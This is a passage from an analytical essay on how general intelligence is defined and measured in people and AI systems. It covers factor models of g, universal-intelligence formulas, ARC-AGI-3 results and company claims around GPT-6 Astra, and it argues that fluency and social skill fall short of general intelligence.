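The true correlations are probably stronger, because short tests are unreliable and so understate them. MacCann and colleagues (2014) used factor models, which allow for measurement error, to study emotional intelligence together with other abilities in American college students. They concluded that emotional intelligence is a broad ability in the middle level of the hierarchy, under *g*. Understanding emotions is therefore related to general intelligence but distinct from it.

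Hargadon's argument needs more than that, because if social skill were enough for general intelligence, people with more of it should be better at almost everything, and the evidence points to a modest tendency at most. But recognizing a feeling in a photograph is a small part of social coordination. Nobody has measured skill at bargaining, alliances and promises in large samples as carefully as vocabulary, so we don't know how closely those skills correlate with *g*.

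### Why *g* is not an evolved organ

In *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation* (2004), Satoshi Kanazawa combined Spearman's finding with evolutionary theory to ask what *g* evolved for. He proposed that general intelligence evolved to solve problems that were new to our ancestors and did not recur, for which natural selection could not have provided ready-made solutions.

In *Why g Is Not an Adaptation* (2006), Denny Borsboom and Conor Dolan replied that Kanazawa had confused what people have in common with how they differ. An adaptation is a trait that members of a species share, such as an eye, but psychologists derive *g* from differences between people. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, there would be no differences to correlate and therefore no *g*, but people could still think as well as before.

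Evolution explains why people have two hands, but differences in how many hands people have mostly come from accidents, so studying those differences would reveal very little about what hands are for. Similarly, natural selection may well have given everyone an ability to improvise. That ability could be what Kanazawa had in mind, but it isn't *g*, which describes differences between people. So even if Hargadon were completely right about why human intelligence evolved, it would not follow that social skill and *g* are the same, or even closely related.

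### A general factor among language models

Researchers can apply Spearman's method to machines by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Ilić and Gignac did this in 2024 with 591 models and 12 benchmarks. According to Krakauer, they found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation. They preferred to call it "achievement" because it resembled accumulated knowledge and they found little evidence of fluid reasoning.

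Krakauer then asked whether this factor had changed over time. The data covered 39 models and 14 benchmarks from February 2019 to December 2025, but more than half of the scores were missing. Every pair of benchmarks with enough scores to compare was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. The main analysis used five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science.

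| Models compared on the five benchmarks | Number of models | Variation due to the general factor |
|---|---|---|
| All models with complete scores | 19 | 90% |
| The same models, adjusted for release date | 19 | 77% |
| Models from March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| Models from April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

The adjustment for release date matters because newer models tend to be better at everything, which makes scores on all the benchmarks rise together. Even after this adjustment, the general factor is stronger than the one usually found in people.

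Krakauer's title refers to the fall from 92% to 77%. Krakauer attributes the fall to companies specializing their models, for example by training them to write code, reason at length or use tools. Earlier, companies had all made larger models and trained them on more text, which improved every ability. This explanation is plausible, but each period has only seven models, and Krakauer treats much of the analysis as provisional for lack of data. Higher scores could also have contributed to the fall, since the average rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. When most models get most questions right, a benchmark can no longer separate them well, and its correlations with other benchmarks may weaken even if no company has specialized.

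A strong general factor would not make any of these models generally intelligent. Correlations don't depend on how high the scores are, so if every model's score on every benchmark were halved, the factor would be just as strong. The five benchmarks also don't cover conversation or coordination, so the study can't show whether the most socially skilled models are also the best at other things.

### Measuring the generality of one system

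Because *g* describes a population, it can't measure how general a particular person or machine is. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) offers a measure of individual generality, which it separates from capability, or how much a system can do. A fully general system solves every kind of problem up to some level of difficulty, beyond which its success drops sharply.

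To use the measure, researchers arrange problems by difficulty, *h*, and plot the share that the system solves at each level, ψ(*h*). Capability is the area under the curve:

*capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh*

Generality depends on how much the successes are spread out along the scale of difficulty:

*spread = √(2 ∫ h·ψ(h) dh − capability²)*

*generality = 1 ÷ spread*

Suppose problems range in difficulty from 0 to 10, and half the problems at each level are social. An all-rounder solves every problem up to level 5 and none above it. The imaginary negotiator solves all the social problems and no others, which is half the problems at every level.

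| | All-rounder | Negotiator |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 5 |
| ∫ *h*·ψ(*h*) d*h* | 12.5 | 25 |
| Spread | √(25 − 25) = 0 | √(50 − 25) = 5 |
| Generality | infinite | 0.2 |

The two are equally capable, but only the all-rounder is as general as possible. A system that could do only very easy tasks, but of every kind, would also be completely general. This fits Agüera y Arcas's view that the first large language models were general even though they were not very good at anything. Since a system can be general with so little ability, people must mean more than generality by AGI.

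Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried the measure on people, animals and machines. In one test, 48 people and 12 computer programs continued series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns solved some hard series but failed on easy ones with other patterns, so they were capable but less general than most of the people. In another, 496 people solved mazes, and capability had almost no correlation with generality (0.03). No single factor explained more than about 12% of the variation in the maze results, yet some individuals were very general, which an analysis based on *g* would not have shown.

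The measure is only as good as the scale used to rate difficulty. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues ranked 419 programs that classify flowers, a neural network was the most capable under one definition of difficulty, but a much simpler statistical method was the most capable under another. Comparing difficulty across subjects is even harder, because nobody knows what level of algebra is as difficult as calming a jealous friend.

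*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes measuring only generality instead of searching for a hidden trait called intelligence. The paper points out that users don't always prefer the models that score better on a well-known test of abstract reasoning. Its basic definition of generality is a model's average performance over a chosen range of tasks, though it also argues that an evaluation has to include how much performance varies across them. The average depends heavily on which tasks are chosen. If nine in ten were social, a model that succeeded only at social tasks would score 90%.

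### A definition of AGI built on the human hierarchy

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) turned the hierarchy of human abilities into a checklist for AI in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as good as those of a well-educated adult. They took McGrew's broad abilities, left out the physical and some of the sensory ones, and made each of the resulting ten worth 10% of a total score, with 100% meaning AGI.

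In people, tests of reasoning with unfamiliar problems predict performance on many other tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this need not hold for AI. They therefore gave all ten abilities the same weight and added up the results, rather than using Spearman's *g*. Their approach treats general intelligence as a collection of abilities, while *g* refers to how abilities correlate.

Many of the tests come from school exams or existing benchmarks. The mathematics tests range from arithmetic to calculus. A test of long-term memory might have a model read a 3,000-word story and answer questions about it in a new session, after two days' worth of other experiences and without looking anything up. An AI shop manager that forgets its own attendance policy would do badly on this test.

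The table gives the published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. The last column gives calculated scores for an imaginary "perfect talker", which has complete command of written and spoken language and understands what other people believe and want, but can do nothing else.

| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Perfect talker |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | 0% |
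| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Reasoning with new problems | 0% | 7% | 2% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | 0% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% | 8% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | **25%** |

GPT-5's total is out of date, but nobody seems to have published a full score for a newer model. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the definition's website in August 2026, and AGI Society notes that some proposed dimensions of general intelligence have not been directly tested on GPT-6 Astra. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4, released between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, to score higher than GPT-5 if it had tools, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%.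 The large gains in mathematics since then can't raise the total, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics. Any improvement has to come from the other abilities, above all memory, vision and speed.

### What the perfect talker lacks

The perfect talker scores the full 10% for reading and writing, and 8% for hearing and speech, where it loses marks only for rhythm and music. It scores another 3% for quickly producing ideas, alternative phrasings and words that share a feature such as a rhyme, and 2% for reading and writing fast. Language therefore contributes 23%, and theory of mind brings the total to 25%.

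Some of these choices are debatable. A generous scorer might also count commonsense knowledge (which includes knowing what makes people angry), short-term memory for text, and the ability to think of several solutions to a practical problem. These would raise the total by 5 points, to 30%. By this definition, fluency and social understanding are still far from enough for general intelligence.

Hargadon could fairly object that the checklist neglects social life. Hendrycks and colleagues say interpersonal skills are spread over several of the abilities, but nothing on the list tests whether a model can reach an agreement or keep a promise. If we add social coordination as an eleventh ability with the same weight as the others, and give the perfect talker full marks for it, the total score is 35 out of 110, or about 32%. Social coordination would need about 87% of the weight to bring the total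 up to 90%, and only someone who already accepted Hargadon's definition would choose that weighting.

Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice, not a finding about intelligence. Aguilera Briones observes that the human theory fixes the list of abilities, but whoever applies it must decide how to weight them, adapt human tests to machines and combine the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a total score can hide a crippling weakness, since a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia.

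Fourati therefore combines the ten scores in a way that penalizes gaps. In an ordinary average, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, allows much less of this, since a single zero makes the result zero. Fourati averages over a range of such methods, from lenient to strict, and gets 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. The perfect talker, with five zeros, would get about 6% by the same method, slightly less than GPT-4.

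However, Fourati's penalty depends heavily on how the calculation handles a zero. A single zero would make the whole geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny number. GPT-5's geometric mean is about 15% if its long-term memory counts as a millionth of the full mark and about 39% if it counts as a hundredth, though no memory test is precise enough to distinguish those two memory scores.

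A better reply for a defender of the sufficiency claim is that the perfect talker could not exist. One of the writing tasks is an essay on whether office staff should work from home, and a good essay needs facts and arguments as well as clear sentences. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that the ten abilities depend on one another. A real system that earned full marks for writing would probably also earn some for knowledge and reasoning, bringing its total well above 25%. But those extra points would be for knowledge and reasoning, not language, and the system would still need long-term memory, vision and mathematics to reach 100%.

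## Definitions by goals achieved and by speed of learning

A checklist of human abilities is poorly suited to judging a fly, a robot or a program that works nothing like a human mind. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would cover all of these. They compared many experts' informal definitions and settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. Neither definition mentions language or other people, so social skill has no special weight under either.

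### Rewards in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter treat every task as an exchange in which an agent acts and its environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. They use rewards because they can't assume every agent understands instructions. A dog, for example, learns more from treats than from explanations. An agent without language can therefore still be intelligent by their definition.

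In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, a guess of two heads is right 81% of the time, and an intelligent player will notice the bias and switch to it.

An agent's universal intelligence, written Υ, combines its results in all environments:

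*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)*

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions in light of what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
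- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58, but 58 would count as a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

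Combining many environments also limits the effect of luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?" He hands over the note if the player says yes and keeps it if the player says no. By the thirteenth note, a sensible player has learned to say yes every time, but doesn't know that the man will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who has noticed no pattern may say no and survive, but would do badly in most other games.

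A toy case with six environments shows how the weights work. A social specialist earns the full reward in three social environments and nothing in the other three, while an all-rounder earns 0.4 in all six. The program lengths are invented.

| Environment | Program length | Weight | Specialist's reward | All-rounder's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find which of two buttons pays | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.4 |
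| Continue a number series | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Get out of a small maze | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Take turns with a partner | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Tell a liar from an honest stranger | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Bargain over a price | 7 bits | 1/128 | 1 | 0.4 |
| **Weighted sum** | | | **0.055** | **0.197** |

In a plain average the specialist would win, by 0.5 to 0.4. With the weights, the all-rounder scores more than three times as high.

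Real social life would count for even less, because a program that simulates a human being has to be far longer than one that simulates a maze, and 100 extra bits divide an environment's weight by about 10^30. The same reasoning gives Deep Blue a very low score, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. They wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning programs, since much of the human brain is specialized for human senses.

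By this definition, fluency and social coordination are far from enough for general intelligence. A system with only these abilities would be a specialist like Deep Blue. One objection is that the result in the toy case depends heavily on the weights.

### Objections to the measure

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires knowing what every shorter program does, but some of those run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. Legg and Veness (2011) describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable" in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, so a calculation can approach the true value, but nobody can know how close it is. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating Υ by generating random programs, using each as an environment, and weighting the agent's results by program length.

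They don't regard this as a flaw in the definition. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern of any kind, although a real test can look for only some patterns. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. This is a good reply, but nobody can calculate the Υ of a current language model.

The weights are a more serious problem. The 2025 paper *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weighting. Even someone who accepts the razor must decide what counts as simple. A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, just as the instructions for a dance are shorter for someone who already knows the steps. Legg and Hutter therefore measure all lengths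 on one chosen computer, the reference machine.

If a different reference machine had a model of human beings built in, the three social programs might take 2, 3 and 4 bits and the other three 5, 6 and 7. The all-rounder's score would still be 0.197, but the specialist's would rise to 0.438, reversing their ranking even though neither agent had changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this can happen to any agent. For any fixed rule of behavior that a computer can follow, some choice of machine brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes. They give most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys the rule but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it. They call this a "dogmatic prior" because the threat of hell, meaning the permanent loss of reward, keeps the agent following the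 rule. With an unfavorable choice of machine, AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to get the highest possible score, can come close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

The choice of machine does much less harm in prediction than in choosing actions. A predictor receives the right answer after every mistake, so a bad starting point causes only a limited number of errors. But an agent that wrongly predicts a bad result from an action may never try it, and so never correct the mistake.

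Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. That may be true, since the 2015 proof relies on contrived machines that nobody would choose. But researchers have not found a natural way to choose a reference machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that we could require the machine to be easy to simulate on another machine, but then we would have to choose that one.

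Hargadon could use this freedom to choose a machine that makes social environments simple, but he would need a reason for the choice that doesn't assume his conclusion. Without one, the choice would be no better supported than giving social coordination 87% of the weight in the checklist of human abilities.

### Skill that practice can buy

Fast learning raises an agent's score to some extent on Legg and Hutter's measure, because slow learners collect less reward while they learn. Using less computing power does not raise the score. Legg and Hutter reject definitions, such as Pei Wang's, that require an agent to work with limited resources. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

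Chollet gives learning a much larger role, defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what the learner already knew and how much experience it needed. Suppose Ines and a computer program both learn a new card game until they win 70% of their games against the same opponents. Ines needs 40 games, while the program needs 4 million. They are equally skilled, but Ines is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. Her 40 games would be less impressive if she had played a nearly identical game since childhood, which is why the definition accounts for prior knowledge.

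Chollet discounts practice because developers can produce skill at almost any fixed task by building in a solution or supplying enough examples. We can infer little from the resulting performance about how the system would handle a task that nobody had prepared it for. A language model's fluency comes from training on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so by itself it is weak evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense. The same is true of a model's skill at persuading strangers.

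Social life could still provide a good test. A woman who moves to a remote village and learns within a week whom to greet first and what to give in return for a gift is acquiring skills efficiently. To test a model this way, researchers could place it among people whose customs are not recorded in any book and count how many encounters it needs to get along with them. The score would depend on how quickly the model learned the customs, so it would get no credit for already being charming.

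### Games without instructions

Chollet's tests use puzzles and games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them, says they measure general intelligence through "skill acquisition efficiency". The latest, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small video games.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes games in which the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 colored squares and a list of permitted actions, with no explanation of the rules or the goal. The player has to work out which squares form objects, what each action does and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions used on each level with the number that people needed when they first saw the game. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

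ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom the foundation did not select for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. This is fairly demanding because it excludes people who gave up.

The first results seemed to provide a real example of a fluent system with little general intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, by the blogger ddxgz, reports that in spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Both could discuss almost any subject but could hardly play games that ordinary people can solve.

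Later results showed that the setup was part of the problem. OpenAI reported in July that its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did far better when it could keep its reasoning from one step to the next and condense long histories (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. With no change to the models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached about 99% on the public games. The method was generous because it ran a second model on any game where the first scored below 80 and kept the better result. Even so, scores near zero clearly understated what such models could do.

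GPT-6 Astra's results in September also depended on the setup. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other setup, called the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests. ARC Prize tested both setups at several levels of reasoning effort, three of which are shown here.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Cost | Reasoning kept | Cost |
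|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |

Many reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Sol's figure came from the standard setup, where Astra scored 62.7%. Going from 7.8% to 62.7% in less than three months is still a very large improvement.

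When it kept its reasoning and ran at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

Astra kept notes on each game in a private shorthand, recording where things were, what each control did and which steps should come next. In a third setup, it could also write and run code. For a maze full of guards, it wrote a program to find a path, added rules for combat and then modeled the guards' patrols.

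Constantin's headline overstates how much the software around the model contributed to the 99.9% score. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games and mostly preserves what Astra has worked out. People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the higher score seems the fairer comparison with human players. The standard setup is better for comparing companies' models, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games even with that setup.

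Current models still can't quite do so. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% when its reasoning is kept but 70.3% in the standard setup, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. Similarly, the AI managers Luna and Mona handled short dealings well but went wrong once they could no longer see their earlier decisions.

When ARC Prize released the test, it warned that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated the warning for Astra. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet moved his forecast of AGI earlier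 because progress had been twice as fast as he predicted.

The results count against the claim that fluency is sufficient, even though the best models now pass. On ARC Prize's results page for autumn 2026, GPT-6.2 scored 100%, but Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55%. Some of that gap may come from differences in setup, but these smaller models also converse fluently, and their low scores would be hard to explain if command of language were enough for learning unfamiliar tasks.

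### Does it matter how much a model has read?

ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a player takes in a game but not the learning the player did beforehand, which is where many critics think language models fall short. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power for the simplest query. He said it would be more compact than a person and would have "read far less than us", yet learn and reason much better.

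Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million by age 20. Developers train leading models on trillions of words, at least several thousand times as many.

Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues, whose *Nature* commentary argued that AI already has human-level intelligence, reply with an example from chess. A player who took ten years to become a master is as good as one who took a year, if they now play equally well. Likewise, Chen and his colleagues argue, a model that can do what people do has the ability, however long it took to acquire.

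The reply is right about chess, but the example shows only that slow learners can be highly skilled, which Chollet never denied. If both masters took up Go, most people would expect the one who had learned chess in a year to do better. Slow learning in the past is a reason to expect slow learning in the future, and general intelligence is partly the ability to cope with new tasks.

Language models don't fit the example well, however, because they learn in two ways. Training changes a model's weights slowly and requires huge amounts of text. A trained model can also learn within a single task from what it has just seen, without changing its weights. Astra was quick at this second kind of learning, even if its training was inefficient. The bet against the slow chess master would have failed against Astra, at least in these games.

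Chollet's definition still doesn't clearly rank Astra above people, because the definition also accounts for prior knowledge. ARC Prize keeps some games hidden so that models can't memorize them, and the games require only basic knowledge that everyone shares. But a developer could still train a model on thousands of similar games, and Astra might have needed few actions because of such training.

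People also start with prior knowledge, from millions of years of evolution and a childhood spent handling objects, and some of the human players had surely played video games before. We have no common unit for comparing evolved knowledge with a few trillion words of text, so Astra could be a better learner than people or a much worse one, depending on how we count each.

Bach's complaint about computing power is easier to quantify. ARC Prize estimates that a human brain would use 0.6 cents of electricity in a 90-minute session of about nine games, while Astra's runs cost thousands of dollars. The price of a run covers more than electricity, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. Whether the gap matters depends on the definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter say that having a small brain would not make a clever rat any cleverer. By the same reasoning, Astra is no less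 clever because it runs in a large data center.

### Measuring generality instead

Dhar and colleagues would avoid such disputes by measuring only a model's generality instead of asking how intelligent it is. They argue that tests of intelligence usually combine three assumptions: that we want systems that can do many things (generality), that a fixed set of tasks is enough to judge them (stability), and that success comes from an underlying trait called intelligence (realism). They think only the first is necessary.

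They illustrate this with three engineers who each design a robot for handball, badminton and polo. The first engineer optimizes the robot for all three sports, and it does well at each. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, so the robot fails at polo. The third tries to build a general "athletic intelligence" and fails, because the three sports' demands are incompatible.

The example shows that someone can aim for breadth without believing in a hidden trait. It doesn't rule out such a trait, because Dhar and colleagues stipulate that the sports are incompatible. The first robot succeeds at polo because its designer included polo from the start, so Chollet would want to know how it managed with a fourth sport that nobody had mentioned.

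Dhar and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect broad testing to help predict a system's performance on new tasks. Testing on *n* tasks shrinks the bound on how far measured performance can differ from performance on further tasks by a factor of about √*n*. With 25 tasks, the bound is about a fifth as large as with one. This holds only if the new tasks come from the same source as the old ones, so a model's results on 25 puzzle games give no such guarantee about how well it would run a café.

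Under this proposal, fluency and social skill are not enough unless most of the chosen tasks are social. Current models do well compared with earlier machines because they attempt almost anything that people can put into words, and the best of them can also learn games without instructions. The amount of text they needed does not affect their score, so Bach's objection no longer applies.

However, the proposal has much the same problem as Legg and Hutter's measure, because the choice of tasks plays the same role as the weights in Υ. Before anyone can report how general GPT-6 Astra is, someone has to decide how many of the tasks should be proofs, games or quarrels between neighbors.

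## Thresholds for AGI and superintelligence, and what depends on them

Companies usually treat AGI as a threshold, a standard of performance that a machine either meets or doesn't. They rarely discuss it in terms of weighted environments or speed of learning. OpenAI's threshold concerns paid work, while researchers at Google DeepMind compare machines with skilled adults on a wide range of tasks. The usual thresholds for ASI are higher. A machine that could only converse would meet none of these thresholds, so Hargadon's claim that superintelligence already exists has little bearing on most forecasts and warnings about superintelligence.

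### Outperforming people at paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The word "autonomous" excludes a system that answers only when asked. "Outperform" means a system must do better than people, and "most" excludes one that does so in only a few occupations.

The charter doesn't specify how to count work, and whether a machine meets the threshold can depend on the method. Suppose a town has 60 cleaners who earn $30,000 a year and 40 lawyers who earn $150,000. A machine that outperforms every lawyer but cannot clean does better than people in 40% of the jobs, which is less than half, but those jobs account for 77% of the town's pay. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers to count by pay. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, describe his "Economic Turing Test", which an AI passes if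 it does a job and the employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would consider "transformative AI" to have arrived once AI could pass for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

Social skill is very valuable in sales, mediation and management. The imaginary negotiator who cannot find a bug or plan a week of meals might outperform people in some of these jobs, but these jobs fall far short of making up most of the economy. Fluency and social coordination are therefore not enough to meet the charter's threshold.

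Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, questions why economic value should set the threshold. She told Information Age, for *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), that the charter favors productivity over care, ethical judgment and social knowledge. Her objection lends Hargadon some support, because a grandmother who keeps the peace at family dinners uses the ability he considers central, and the charter's definition doesn't count it. But if the definition were expanded to include unpaid social life, it would still include all the other work.

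### DeepMind's levels

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, replace the single threshold with a scale. They rate performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) separately from generality (how many kinds of task it does that well). They leave out physical tasks but include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. The table gives their levels with some of their 2023 examples.

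| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small tasks through a website |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | Top 10% of skilled adults | Grammar checkers | None yet |
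| 4: Exceptional | Top 1% of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet (this would be ASI) |

The higher levels are demanding because of the comparison group. A system's English writing, for example, is compared with that of people literate and fluent in English, not that of all people.

The scale also explains why people who agree about what a model can do may disagree about whether it is AGI. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 claim that AGI was already here at the Emerging level, and OpenAI's charter at the Exceptional level. They think most other definitions are closest to Competent AGI. Many researchers would therefore call a Competent model AGI, even though it would be two levels below OpenAI's standard.

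Morris and colleagues also want AGI to be defined by what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it. A machine might diagnose illnesses better than doctors in a country where only doctors may legally diagnose. If a machine had to have replaced workers to count as AGI, that country's medical law would help determine whether this one qualified.

Morris and colleagues set a system's level by the standard it meets on "most" tasks, but they leave open which tasks count and how many are enough. Suppose a model attempts ten equally important tasks. It reaches the top 10% of skilled adults on six of them and the top half on two more, but is only slightly better than a beginner at the other two. The model is an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, a Competent AGI if it means 80%, and only an Emerging AGI if it means 90%. Morris and colleagues expect the right share to be very high, though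 probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

DeepMind researchers later tried to settle which abilities should count toward general intelligence in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Shane Legg, who helped popularize the term AGI, is among the paper's authors. Social cognition is one of the framework's ten faculties, so a model with poor social skills would have one gap, while a model with only social skills would have nine.

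In Morris and colleagues' framework, a system that was more persuasive than any human but could do nothing else would be "Superhuman Narrow AI", the same category as AlphaFold. They also say that passing the Turing test is clearly not enough for AGI, partly because people are so easy to fool.

### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Information Age, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that people might one day say AGI began with this model. He was especially impressed by how quickly it could work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

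AGI Society's complaint that neither man named a definition may be unfair to Brockman. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". That phrase appears in OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*, although The Next Web attributes it to the charter. Even if Brockman had that definition in mind, it doesn't include a test. Johnson asks which humans it refers to, what the systems must be smarter at, and which tools they may use.

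Huang had a commercial interest in the claim. The Next Web reports that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and that his post mentioned the 100,000 or more Nvidia chips used to train Astra and another 400,000 on the way. He was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, who had called the city "the birthplace of AGI". Huang's commercial interest is a good reason to ask him for evidence, but it doesn't show that he was wrong.

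OpenAI's own launch posts listed benchmark results and did not use the term AGI, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called an "irrelevant marketing term". On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Huang's and Pachocki's views are compatible, since a machine that really had reached human breadth would be a reason for caution, although The Next Web presents them as opposite readings of the same model. Investors seem to have taken little notice of the announcement, according to the headline of Roytburg (2026), *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

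The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accepts that criticism of Huang but accuses Marcus of switching to a harder standard. Marcus had helped to develop Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires the abilities of a well-educated adult, but his reply used ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had named for a bet. Forrester says several of these are closer to tests of superintelligence than of AGI. This is a fair point, since one task requires Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, which almost no human makes. But nobody has published Astra's score on Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, so Huang's claim is not established by the easier standard either.

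### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

AGI Society then did what Huang and Brockman had not, and compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. It began by observing that no test of AGI has general acceptance. The proposals differ enormously in what they ask for:

- The imitation game asks for humanlike conversation.
- The Lovelace Test asks a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain by how they built it.
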